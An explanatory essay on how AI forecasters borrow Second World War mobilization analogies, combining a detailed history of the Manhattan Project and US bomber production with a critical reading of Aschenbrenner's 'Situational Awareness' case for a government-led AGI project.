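# Wartime mobilization analogies in AI scenarios and essays, 2024 to 2026

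## What did the United States do in the Second World War, and how fast?

Writers who expect very capable artificial intelligence (AI) within a few years often cite the American war effort of 1940 to 1945, the best-known case of a government spending heavily and urgently to develop a new technology and produce an enormous quantity of hardware. Some of these writers infer that the US government could run a similar AI project, and others that industry could build chips, power plants and factories much faster than it does in peacetime.

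Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI. They measure a training run by its total arithmetic operations (FLOP). Supplying compute takes chips, buildings and electricity, which is the basis for the comparison with wartime factories.

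Writers on AI borrow two models from the war. A crash program is a single urgent project that gets money and priority to reach one technical goal, and the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, is the usual example. Production mobilization is the redirection of a whole economy's factories, materials and labor to war goods such as aircraft, ships and tanks. The bomb's builders did not know whether their device would work, while the aircraft makers mostly knew how to build an airplane and had to learn how to build a hundred times as many. The B-29, the bomber that carried the atomic bomb, cost more than the Manhattan Project. In *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field 2018), the economic historian Alexander Field puts the B-29 at more than $3 billion and the Manhattan Project at about $2 billion.

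### The Manhattan Project

In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in Berlin. Physicists soon realized that each split released neutrons that could split more nuclei, and that an unchecked chain reaction of this kind would cause an explosion. According to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the first approach to the American government came in March 1939, when George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy, which expressed interest but did nothing more.

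Albert Einstein's letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated August 2, 1939, led to federal action, but slowly. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), the Energy Department's official history, Roosevelt took more than two months to meet Alexander Sachs, the economist who carried the letter. Roosevelt then appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which first spent money in February 1940, a total of $6,000. University scientists did most of the work in 1939 and 1940, chiefly with money from private foundations.

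Some of the slowness came from the physics. Only one part in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (a form of the element with a slightly different weight) that a bomb could use. It is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it by a weight difference of less than one percent. With the equipment of 1940, a single machine would have needed 27,000 years to collect a gram. Plutonium, the other bomb material, was unknown until Glenn Seaborg's group discovered it in February 1941. Enrico Fermi, who later ran the first reactor, thought in 1939 that an atomic bomb was unlikely.

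Vannevar Bush, who by then directed the government's wartime science, asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review in 1941. Its report of May 17 described a bomb as possible at some indeterminate date, but certainly not before 1945. A second review in July could not promise any immediate use. Days later, Bush received a British study, the MAUD report, which changed his mind. It calculated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and that one could be ready in about two years, though the May report's estimate of the date proved more accurate.

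Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on October 9, 1941. Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, and to go no further than research and development without new authority, though histories often describe this meeting as the decision to build the bomb. In November a third Academy review agreed that a bomb was feasible and estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 to $100 million. Roosevelt answered on January 19, 1942, in a handwritten note that began "V. B. OK". Gosling's chronology lists the note as approval of production, while the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* treats it as a tentative go-ahead. The Department's reading fits later events better, because Roosevelt did not approve pilot plants until June 17, when he also handed construction to the Army, and did not approve detailed plans for full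 production until December 28.

The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942, and Leslie Groves took command on September 17. From then on, the project looks like what people mean by "the Manhattan Project." In November Groves's superiors took three methods of making bomb material straight from the laboratory to industrial scale, without a pilot stage. They did so three weeks before Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. They funded several methods in parallel because nobody could tell which would work in time, and they accepted the waste. The first large electromagnetic separator broke down in December 1943. In July 1944 the Los Alamos laboratory abandoned its first plutonium bomb design and reorganized around another. Gosling judges that success went from doubtful to probable only between the summer of 1944 and the following spring.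 The Trinity test at Alamogordo took place on July 16, 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki on August 9.

How long the project took therefore depends on where the count starts. The intervals below, to the nearest month, use Gosling's dates.

| Starting point | Date | Time to the Trinity test |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter | August 2, 1939 | 5 years 11 months |
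| Roosevelt tells Bush to establish feasibility and cost | October 9, 1941 | 3 years 9 months |
| Roosevelt approves pilot plants and Army construction | June 17, 1942 | 3 years 1 month |
| Groves takes command | September 17, 1942 | 2 years 10 months |
| Roosevelt approves full production plans | December 28, 1942 | 2 years 7 months |

Writers who say the United States built the bomb in under three years and writers who say it took six are describing the same events. The shorter count leaves out the period when physicists learned what could be built, and a crash program could not have begun without that knowledge. But Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* warns that the longer count obscures a change of direction in late 1942. Officials sometimes had an interest in obscuring it, because fear of a German bomb justified the early research more easily than the later work.

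### Orders, plants and materials

The United States mobilized production in steps rather than through a single decision. From 1938, Congress let the Army place small "educational orders" with manufacturers so that they could practice making military goods. British and French aircraft orders followed, bringing foreign money for American plants. In May 1940 Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023), a study of the aircraft industry, reports that the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets judged that the country lacked the capacity. Conscription came in September 1940 and Lend-Lease, the program of supplies to allies, in March 1941.

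Field (2025) calculates in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the United States had spent barely a twentieth of what its military would cost from 1940 until victory, after adjusting for inflation. Manufacturers had finished one in twelve of the war's aircraft by then, mostly the smaller and cheaper ones. But the early orders had started construction of factories and assembly lines that take a year or more to build, and without those orders the output of 1942 would have been much lower.

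The government paid for much of the new plant. Field puts government-owned capital in manufacturing at about 8 percent of the private stock in 1941, 27 percent in 1942, 41 percent in 1943 and 50 percent in 1944, so by then the government owned a third of all manufacturing capital in the country. A company that built a bomber factory with its own money risked having no use for it after the war, and public ownership removed that risk. Most aircraft makers were also protected from cost overruns by cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, under which the government reimbursed their audited costs and added a fee per aircraft agreed in advance. Ilzetzki notes that the law held markups to 4 percent by the end of the war, that officials renegotiated many contracts afterwards, and that most aircraft firms earned thinner margins than in peacetime.

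New factories also needed metal and machine tools, and the car industry was using them. In 1939 it took 18 percent of the country's steel, 80 percent of its rubber and 34 percent of its lead. According to Field, the manufacturers resisted cutbacks through 1941, wrongly arguing that only a small part of their equipment could make weapons. They agreed to modest reductions from August. After Pearl Harbor the government stopped seeking their agreement and banned sales of new cars from January 1, 1942. It halted production on February 22. Half-finished assemblies and many specialized tools were sent to be melted down, and no new cars came off the lines until October 1945. The government also halted production of refrigerators, washing machines and television sets.

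The government then had to decide who got the steel. The War Production Board, which Roosevelt created in January 1942, first relied on priority ratings, under which suppliers filled the highest-rated orders first. The services handed out so many high ratings that suppliers soon learned very little from them. Field describes 1942 as a year of shortages and hoarding, with production lines that stopped and started. From 1943 the Board used the Controlled Materials Plan instead. It estimated how much steel, copper and aluminum would be available each quarter and divided that supply among the Army, the Navy and other claimants, who passed shares down to their contractors along with their orders. A separate agency in Dayton, Ohio, scheduled aircraft production. The government also froze wages at their March 1942 level and had to approve any increase.

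### Willow Run

The most famous product of this system was the Ford Motor Company's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan. In January 1941 Ford's manufacturing chief, Charles Sorensen, went to California to see how Consolidated Aircraft made the B-24, a four-engine heavy bomber. Sherman writes in a local history of the plant that Ford's visitors thought Consolidated's methods were 35 years behind the car industry's. Overnight in his hotel room, Sorensen sketched a $200 million factory with 100,000 workers that would finish a bomber every hour, compared with the previous goal of one a day.

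Workers broke ground on Ford's Willow Run plant on April 18, 1941, according to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*. The first Ford-made B-24 followed within 14 months, and the plant reached a bomber an hour about two years after that, according to the Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame*. In the meantime, the Army Air Forces kept changing the airplane in light of combat, but Ford's methods needed a fixed design because every change meant new tools and dies along the line. Critics called the plant "Will it Run". Harry Truman, then the senator leading an investigation into waste in war production, inspected it in April 1942 and again in February 1943 and came away unimpressed.

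The official acceptance figures in *Aircraft and Equipment*, the Army Air Forces' published statistics, show the delay. The Army accepted 24 complete bombers from Willow Run in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. Consolidated's San Diego plant, whose methods were supposedly antiquated, delivered 1,123 B-24s in 1942 and 2,345 in 1943. The comparison is a little unfair to Ford, because Willow Run also shipped 1,893 kits of parts to other assembly plants over the whole war. But the older factory supplied more finished bombers in the first two years of American fighting.

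The plant nearly met its goal in April 1944, three years after groundbreaking. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a museum history, reports 453 airplanes in 468 working hours, which it gives as one every 63 minutes (the figures work out to 62). The plant ran two nine-hour shifts a day, six days a week, so it finished a bomber about every 95 minutes of calendar time. Its workforce was much smaller than Sorensen had planned. The museum's figure of 15,000 women, some 35 percent of the staff at the peak, implies a total of about 43,000 workers, well under half of his forecast.

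Many "finished" planes still needed work. Field writes that Ford eventually refused to accept more design changes, and that thousands of aircraft flew straight from the mass-production plants to one of 19 modification centers, where mechanics tore out new equipment and replaced it. By September 1944 Ford was planning for 650 planes a month. The government then cut the order because the fighting was moving toward Japan, which required the longer-range B-29.

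### How fast output doubled

Doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to become twice as large, allows growth in different years to be compared. For annual output, it is 12 months × ln 2 ÷ ln(this year's output ÷ last year's). Output in 1941 was 3.23 times that of 1940, a doubling time of 7.1 months. The table uses the same formula for heavy bombers alone and for the Army Air Forces' count of all military aircraft, which includes experimental models and some Canadian production that the United States paid for.

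| Year | All military aircraft | Doubling time | Heavy bombers | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | | 61 | |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 7.1 months | 318 | 5.0 months |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 9.3 months | 2,615 | 3.9 months |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 14.3 months | 9,524 | 6.4 months |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 76 months | 15,173 | 17.9 months |

Over the four years, total output rose almost sixteenfold, doubling about every twelve months on average. The fastest growth came first, from a very small base and largely before the United States entered the war, and each later doubling took longer than the one before.

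The total aircraft count is misleading in one respect, because it counts a trainer and a four-engine bomber equally. Trainers fell from 48 percent of the aircraft in 1941 to 8 percent in 1944. Heavy bomber output therefore better shows what the industry was learning to do. It grew faster than the total, doubling most quickly in 1942, and its growth slowed later.

Monthly aircraft deliveries peaked at 9,086 in March 1944 and had fallen to 6,585 by December. Ilzetzki quotes a War Production Board report that attributes part of the cuts to lower combat losses than planners had expected, and the services were also switching to other models. Factories had not reached a physical limit. The industry kept doubling its output for about three and a half years, but the record doesn't show how much longer it could have done so with unlimited orders.

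### What made the ramp possible

The country began with people and machines to spare after a decade of depression. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944) counted no more than 100,000 aircraft workers in January 1940 and about 2.1 million at the peak in late 1943. Idle labor can explain only the first part of that rise. Ilzetzki, following earlier work by Robert Gordon and Robert Krenn, holds that the economy was close to full employment by Pearl Harbor. After that, new workers had to come from civilian industries that the government was closing down or from people new to factory work, many of them women. Workers also put in longer hours. The average production worker in the median airframe plant worked nearly 50 hours a week in 1942, and plants ran their equipment for about half the hours in the week, compared with roughly 35 percent before and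 after the war.

The United States mass-produced machines that had been designed in peacetime, and was much less successful at getting new ones into service quickly. Field finds that engineers had designed every aircraft the country built in runs of more than 5,000 before Pearl Harbor, and that nearly all had flown by then. Even the B-29, the most advanced, was on order by May 1941. The Liberty ship, a standard freighter of which eighteen yards built 2,710, went back to a British design of 1879.

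It helped that the government bought all the output at a price that covered costs, so no manufacturer had to guess at demand. The armed services also agreed to buy standard models and customize them afterwards, so a plant could, at least in principle, set up a production line and run it without changes.

Workers also got better at the job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put airframe output per employee at 21 pounds in January 1941 and 96 pounds in May 1944. Part of that rise is due to timing, because in January 1941 the industry was hiring people for aircraft it would deliver months later, which lowered the early figure. Economists have still treated wartime aircraft and ships as the classic case of "learning by doing", in which each doubling of cumulative production reduces the labor needed per unit. Ilzetzki and Field have reopened the question of whether mobilization made American industry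 more productive. Their answers appear to contradict each other, but they measure different things.

### Two measures of productivity

Ilzetzki argues that the older studies may have reversed cause and effect. The government sent orders to plants it expected to deliver, so good plants would build up more experience even if experience did not make them more productive. He found this pattern in the monthly records of 61 plants, where the production lines with the most cumulative output had already been more productive a year earlier.

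Ilzetzki looked for changes in demand that had nothing to do with any one plant. When the Army Air Forces found that bombers needed fighter escorts, for example, it ordered more fighters everywhere. He used the output of a broad type of aircraft at all other plants to predict the orders reaching a given production line, then measured what happened there. A one percent increase in demand raised output per hour worked by about a third of a percent within a year. Plants whose equipment or workers were already stretched at the start of the war gained 60 to 100 percent more than plants with slack. He calls this "learning by necessity". The stretched plants switched from near-handmade production to assembly lines, passed work to subcontractors and tried to reduce absenteeism and quitting. *Learning by necessity*, the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024, has the same central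 finding.

This is good evidence that a factory under pressure can produce more than anyone thought it could. But it concerns the assembly of particular aircraft models, and because the method compares production lines with one another, it cannot show what happened to the economy as a whole.

Field measures total factor productivity, meaning output for a given combination of labor and capital, across manufacturing as a whole. He compares 1941 with 1948, two years in which prices and products were reasonably normal. Productivity fell by 1.40 percent a year between them, after rising by 3.05 percent a year from 1929 to 1941. In 2018 he had estimated a fall of only 0.55 percent a year. The difference comes entirely from counting government-owned plants as capital, which raises the growth of capital from 3.90 to 6.75 percent a year. Productivity falls even if one leaves those plants out, which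 answers the possible objection that a half-useless bomber factory should not count so heavily in 1948.

*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field 2023) reports a steeper decline for the war years, 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944. Field reasonably trusts these figures less, since munitions had no market price and someone has to decide how many B-24s one B-29 is worth.

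The same two bombers show how both economists can be right. The cost of a B-24 falls as the workers learn. Then the factory stops, retools and starts on the B-29 at a much higher cost, which also falls. Costs are falling at almost any moment, yet the factory as a whole may be no more productive at the end than at the beginning. Robert Gordon, who believes that the war permanently raised American productivity, replies that people do not forget what they have learned. Field answers that they had learned to make things that the country then stopped making. Transport equipment other than cars, mostly ships and aircraft, rose from 2.2 percent of manufacturing output in 1941 to 20.7 percent in 1944, then fell to 2.7 percent in 1948.

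Field (2026) argues in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* that the economy could produce far more in 1941 than in 1929 because of gains made during the 1930s. If so, mobilization drew on productive capacity that mostly already existed. Gordon is still unpersuaded, but the sharp drop in military output after 1945 is hard to reconcile with his account.

### Business or the state?

Historians also disagree about who deserves the credit. Arthur Herman, in *Freedom's Forge* (2012), gives it to businessmen, especially William Knudsen and Henry Kaiser. Knudsen was the head of General Motors, and Roosevelt brought him to Washington in 1940. Kaiser was a builder who turned to Liberty ships. Herman argues that the effort worked because Washington offered orders and a profit and let the managers work out the rest. He thinks a more centralized system would have produced less.

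Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation* (2016) describes a government that built and owned factories, ran its own shipyards and arsenals, audited its contractors and clawed back their profits, and sometimes seized companies when labor disputes threatened output. Business leaders resented much of this. During the war they also ran a large publicity campaign to present the results as a triumph of free enterprise, and Wilson thinks the campaign did much to shape how the mobilization was later remembered.

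The evidence on money and control favors Wilson. The government held a third of the country's manufacturing capital, which does not look like private enterprise simply selling to the government. Herman has a stronger case on know-how, since no federal department could have laid out a moving assembly line for bombers, and the War Production Board took many of its officials from industry. His account is weakest on 1941. The car makers had the skills and the plants and could clearly see the war coming, but they kept making cars until the government ordered them to stop.

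## How does "Situational Awareness" argue from the Manhattan Project to a state-led AI project?

"Situational Awareness", a 165-page series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, predicts that the US government will take charge of building superintelligence by about 2028. It draws much of its evidence for this from the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company dismissed him that April. According to his account, as given in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outsiders to comment on a safety document, and OpenAI regarded this as a leak. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, so he stood to gain from the buildout he was predicting. He is open about such interests and mentions in his last chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, that he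 bet heavily on the chip maker Nvidia in early 2023.

He calls the government effort "The Project". It would be a state-led AI project, meaning an effort to build AGI or superintelligence that a government directs, whoever owns the laboratories. Aschenbrenner doesn't number his premises, but the argument that runs through his chapters needs these six:

| | Premise | Main evidence | Does it need the wartime comparison? |
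|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI can do an AI researcher's work by about 2027 | Trends in compute and algorithms | No |
| 2 | Automated researchers then produce superintelligence within a few years at most | Estimates of how many copies could run and how much they would speed up research | No |
| 3 | Superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage | The Gulf War of 1991 and the expected pace of weapons research | No |
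| 4 | Private laboratories can neither secure it nor govern it | Espionage cases and the principle of democratic control over weapons | Only for illustration |
| 5 | Officials notice late, then act suddenly, around 2026 or 2027 | The Manhattan Project and the Covid response | Yes, for the most part |
| 6 | They direct development themselves instead of only regulating it | The Manhattan Project and defense contracting | Yes, for the most part |

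If all six hold, The Project is under way between late 2026 and 2028. "Situational Awareness" relies most on the wartime analogy when it moves from technology to politics.

### The case from technology

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner compares OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student, and asks what another jump of that size would bring. The compute used for leading models was roughly tripling every year, and better algorithms were reducing the compute needed for a given result at about the same rate. He multiplies the two trends, calls the product "effective compute", and expects it to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years to the end of 2027. He expects further gains from turning chatbots into agents that can use tools and work on long tasks.

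At their current trends, compute and algorithms would each contribute a factor of about 100 over four years, or 10,000 together. Aschenbrenner's figure is higher, so it requires one of them to reach the upper end of the range he thinks plausible. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) questions the assumptions behind the 2027 date. That dispute is entirely about computing, so the Manhattan Project isn't evidence for either side.

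Aschenbrenner next argues that AI systems doing AI research will lead to an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid AI progress. *From AGI to Superintelligence* estimates that the world will have tens of millions of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, by 2027. At 2024 prices, they could generate about a trillion tokens (fragments of words) an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that is the output of more than 150 million people. He sets aside half of the chips for experiments and rounds the rest to 100 million researchers, which he expects to fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. They would have to share limited compute for experiments, which he calls the most important bottleneck, but he thinks they would use it at least ten times as effectively as people do.

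The chapter also compares the atomic bomb with the hydrogen bomb, which came seven years later and was about a thousand times as powerful. It closes with Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and could not convince anyone that it mattered. These stories make a sudden jump in power easier to imagine, but they aren't evidence that AI will make one, because how neutrons multiply in uranium has no bearing on how fast algorithms improve.

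Even for the military premise, Aschenbrenner argues mainly from the Gulf War, although he also compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons in *The Free World Must Prevail*. The American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, won the ground war in 100 hours, and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. If superintelligence can do decades of weapons research in a few years, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, and he thinks a lead of months might be enough. The argument also requires the lead to last. A scorecard posted two years later under the same title, *Situational Awareness*, objects that if rivals can cheaply copy leading models, concentrated compute gives less of an advantage and the case for The Project is weaker.

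### Spies and chief executives

Aschenbrenner thinks that private companies are unfit to build superintelligence, partly because they can't protect it from theft. A trained model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he says that thousands of people have access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. He cites an unnamed security expert who believed that China could probably steal an AGI's weights even after an all-out private effort to protect them, and that getting the odds of theft below ten percent would take something close to a government project.

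Aschenbrenner's wartime example is graphite. In the fall of 1940, Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite would work as the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Szilard begged him not to publish, and Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. A few months later, the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and, with no published figure to check against, ruled it out. The German program turned to heavy water instead, a mistake that Aschenbrenner believes doomed it.

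This example supports secrecy but is weak support for government control, since university scientists kept the secret by persuading one another. The Army took over nearly two years later, imposed far stricter rules, and still lost the design of the bomb to Soviet spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) also begins at Los Alamos, but concludes that protecting AI weights would take a level of security never seen before. Aschenbrenner's better argument, which doesn't depend on the Manhattan Project, is that a government can vet people intensively, threaten them with prison for leaks and put troops around a building, while a company mostly can't.

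Aschenbrenner also doesn't want a chief executive or a nonprofit board to control what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world. He points out that the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them, presumably referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. He usually uses nuclear weapons as his example, though the principle that elected governments should control military force is much older.

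### Late, then sudden

Aschenbrenner relies much more on history in *The Project*, the chapter that contains the political forecast. There he has to explain why a government that showed only moderate interest in AGI in 2024 would devote trillions of dollars to it by 2028.

"Situational Awareness" uses the experiences of Szilard and Fermi to explain the Manhattan Project's slow start. Szilard's colleagues dismissed his warnings, and the government's uranium committee gave Fermi $6,000, about $135,000 in today's money, after months of waiting. Szilard believed that slow officials delayed the project by at least a year. Aschenbrenner infers that official indifference now is compatible with an enormous program later. This inference is correct but weak, because governments also ignore warnings about technologies that come to nothing, and historians seldom write about those cases. Early neglect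 therefore doesn't show that a crash program is coming.

Aschenbrenner attributes much of the delay to incompetence, but the unsettled physics was also to blame. He partly accepts this, because in his telling most scientists came around as experimental results arrived, and the government followed the scientists. If so, the history suggests that experts must agree before the government acts, but not when that will happen. He expects them to agree because of frightening demonstrations, such as an AI system that helps a novice make a biological weapon or hacks critical systems on its own. He also thinks the discovery of Chinese spies inside American laboratories could set off the political reaction.

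To show how suddenly the government mobilized, Aschenbrenner writes that the United States launched a full-scale bomb effort in December 1941. That date is too early, because Roosevelt did not approve full production until more than fourteen months after his October 1941 meeting with Vannevar Bush. December 1941 was also the month of Pearl Harbor, which the chapter never mentions. If officials became convinced in January 2027 and moved at Roosevelt's pace, they would approve a full-scale AI project in about March 2028. That is still within Aschenbrenner's window, but it requires officials to act with wartime urgency without a war.

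Aschenbrenner uses Covid as his example of urgency without a war. In late February 2020, he could see cases growing exponentially while the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than ten percent of GDP. I think this is stronger evidence than anything from 1941, because it involved the present American political system and happened in peacetime.

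The Covid comparison is weaker as a guide to what the government would then do. Much of the money in 2020 went to keeping households and businesses afloat, which Congress could fund without building anything. Operation Warp Speed, the vaccine program, is a closer match for a crash program, but Aschenbrenner leaves it out. That program paid several competing companies without merging them.

His timetable looks like this:

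| Period | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 2025 to 2026 | AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving and brings large technology companies over $100 billion a year |
| 2026 to 2027 | Officials become frightened and ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI |
| 2027 to 2028 | AI agents begin to automate software engineering and other office jobs, and The Project is under way |
| 2028 to 2029 | The intelligence explosion is under way |
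| 2030 | Superintelligence exists |

The revenue forecast has a political role because Aschenbrenner expects booming AI companies to make people take AI seriously, as he thinks the stock-market crash of March 2020 did for Covid. *How did Leopold do* (2026), a check of his predictions that relied on Anthropic's AI model Claude for most of the analysis, called revenue his clearest miss. He had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best figure in March was $60 billion. An error of that size would delay the public alarm he expects, but it would not prevent it.

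The argument is weaker on the order of events. The government has to act about a year before the intelligence explosion, and Aschenbrenner admits he doesn't know whether it will. The government might not notice until the explosion has begun.

### Institutions from the war

A frightened government could still regulate AI companies and let them keep building AI. Aschenbrenner answers that regulation might suit a slower world, but that an intelligence explosion would be more like a war. He imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety measurements look ambiguous, just as they learn that China has stolen the weights. His case for direct government control therefore depends on how fast AI improves. If superintelligence takes ten years to arrive, he has given little reason to prefer The Project to regulation.

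Groves and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, appear in the chapter only in a photograph, above a list of the tasks that await whoever runs The Project. The photograph suggests a chain of command with an officer in charge of the whole effort and a scientist in charge of the laboratory. But Aschenbrenner also wants the checks and balances of constitutional government, and the Manhattan Project is a poor model for them. He notes that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about it. In a footnote he advises against repeating that, and suggests that the Senate should confirm The Project's key officials. Such openness has a drawback, because secrecy let Groves's superiors bet on three unproven ways of making bomb material without having to defend the waste in public.

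Aschenbrenner expects the relationship between the government and the AI companies to resemble the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture that includes the large cloud-computing firms. He cites the B-29 to show that a company can build a weapon for the state and later profit from what it learned, as Boeing did with the B-47 and B-52 bombers and then the 707 airliner. He expects that AI companies would likewise be free to develop civilian products once the dangerous period had passed.

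Bomber production and the atomic bomb project are awkward models to combine. Wartime aircraft companies built one another's designs, as Ford did with Consolidated's B-24, but remained separate firms. Aschenbrenner wants the leading laboratories to merge, which is closer to Los Alamos. On ownership, his plan is closer to the aircraft model. He notes in another footnote that private companies help make parts of nuclear weapons but may never possess a complete one, and he describes his own proposal as "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. Philipp Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* calls the plan the largest peacetime industrial nationalization in American history. That overstates it, because Aschenbrenner says the government needn't take literal ownership, although he doesn't rule it out.

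Aschenbrenner models his proposed diplomacy on a wartime agreement and a postwar program. In the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. Aschenbrenner proposes a similar alliance with Britain for its AI laboratory DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain, and NATO countries for their industry. Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's program of 1953, offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology. Aschenbrenner would similarly offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they agreed not to build their own.

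"Situational Awareness" proposes making the offer to China once it's clear that the United States will win, and describes the nuclear bargain as the only approach that has been shown to work. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years before Atoms for Peace, and helped sponsor the Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968. The nuclear bargain came from two rivals who both had the weapon and wanted to keep it from others, not from a winner dictating terms to the loser.

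### What the government would do

A few hundred researchers from the merged laboratories would move to a secure site and work under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave. Their data centers would be disconnected from outside networks and as well guarded as a military base. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. The head of The Project would have to put the American economy on a "wartime footing" to make hundreds of millions of GPUs.

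The chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* forecasts a huge expansion in AI chip production with almost no help from the state. A training cluster is a set of connected AI chips, with its buildings and power, that a developer uses to train one model. Aschenbrenner expects companies to pay for larger and larger clusters because each generation of AI earns enough to justify the next. In his forecast, world AI investment doubles every year, and factories make hundreds of millions of GPUs annually by about 2030. He adds that the largest cluster might need a national consortium, and that national security could motivate the spending if profits didn't. Another chapter treats producing the same quantity of chips as a task for a war economy.

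The government would need to mobilize as it did in wartime only if the market wouldn't make the chips anyway, and in that case Aschenbrenner needs to explain who would have to give up their usual business, as car makers did in 1942. He comes closest in a line about using every GPU that the alliance can find. His comparison with wartime borrowing addresses whether the country could afford the investment, not how officials would direct it.

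His requests on power and permits are much more specific. He wants exemptions from National Environmental Policy Act reviews and faster federal approval of transmission lines. He would override utility regulation and use federal authority to obtain land and rights of way. He would also set aside corporate and government climate commitments that stand in the way of natural gas. He believes the United States has enough gas and that the barriers to building are "entirely self-made".

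The permit reforms that "Situational Awareness" proposes are close to Arthur Herman's view of the Second World War, in which Washington clears the way and business builds. A wartime footing is closer to Mark Wilson's view, in which the state owns plants and allocates materials. Congress could pass all the reforms without creating The Project, and the private laboratories that Aschenbrenner distrusts would benefit first.

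### From "will" to "should"

Aschenbrenner writes twice in *The Project* that his main claim is descriptive, a prediction that a government project will happen whether or not anyone likes it. But the same chapter also argues at length that such a project is the only sane option, and *Parting Thoughts* adds that America must lead. The New Atlantis fairly describes him as both calling for a new Manhattan Project and expecting one.

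"Situational Awareness" can reasonably both advocate and predict a government project, as long as it doesn't treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the other. Weak security at private laboratories is a reason to want a government project, but it helps to predict one only if officials see the weakness, agree on the remedy and can get it through Congress. Aschenbrenner is sure that people in Washington will see things his way once the stakes are clear. He offers little evidence about them apart from the examples of 1941 and 2020, though he reports that most of his friends in San Francisco found the idea obvious once they had considered it.

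"Situational Awareness" makes its prediction in weaker and stronger forms. The weakest is that superintelligence will fall mainly within the domain of national security, in some form. This is very plausible, and a mixture of export controls, classified contracts and security rules might satisfy it. The strongest version predicts merged laboratories, a secure site and trillions from Congress by 2028. The essay's best argument for inevitability is that the federal government would obviously step in if a company developed superintelligence tomorrow. This supports only the weak version, because a government can step in without having built anything beforehand.

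"Situational Awareness" moves from forecast to advice in one sentence: "If the government project is inevitable, earlier seems better." Inevitability alone doesn't support that conclusion, because something inevitable can still be better later. The argument also needs the premise that a year of preparation under government direction does more good than the same year with private laboratories in charge and the government uninvolved.

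Aschenbrenner argues that an early start would leave time to improve security before secrets leak, teach officials about the technology, and turn rival companies into a functioning laboratory. These advantages are real, but they have to outweigh the effect on China, whose leaders might respond to a trillion-dollar American weapons project by starting their own sooner. He expects advances in AI to alert Beijing in any case, so he would probably regard this risk as small. But a public appropriation for a national AGI project would be a much clearer signal than the release of another advanced chatbot.

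The larger problem is that a government project might be badly run, in which case starting The Project early could mean more years of bad management. Aschenbrenner says he isn't confident that the government would handle the intelligence explosion well, and he calls the project's competence perhaps the most important open question. In his own history, the uranium committee got the government involved early but achieved little. Progress came after the MAUD report changed Bush's mind. That favors giving officials good technical advice early, which doesn't require taking over the laboratories.

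If a government project is coming regardless, that is a reason to work out its chain of command, checks and balances, and hiring before it starts. Aschenbrenner also asks for this planning and complains that almost nobody has worked on it.

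## How do AI scenarios get from bomber plants to robot factories?

Aschenbrenner uses the Second World War mostly to predict what a government will do. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate how fast factories could switch to making robots. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027 and has superintelligence by December. In 2028 the AI starts to run factories.

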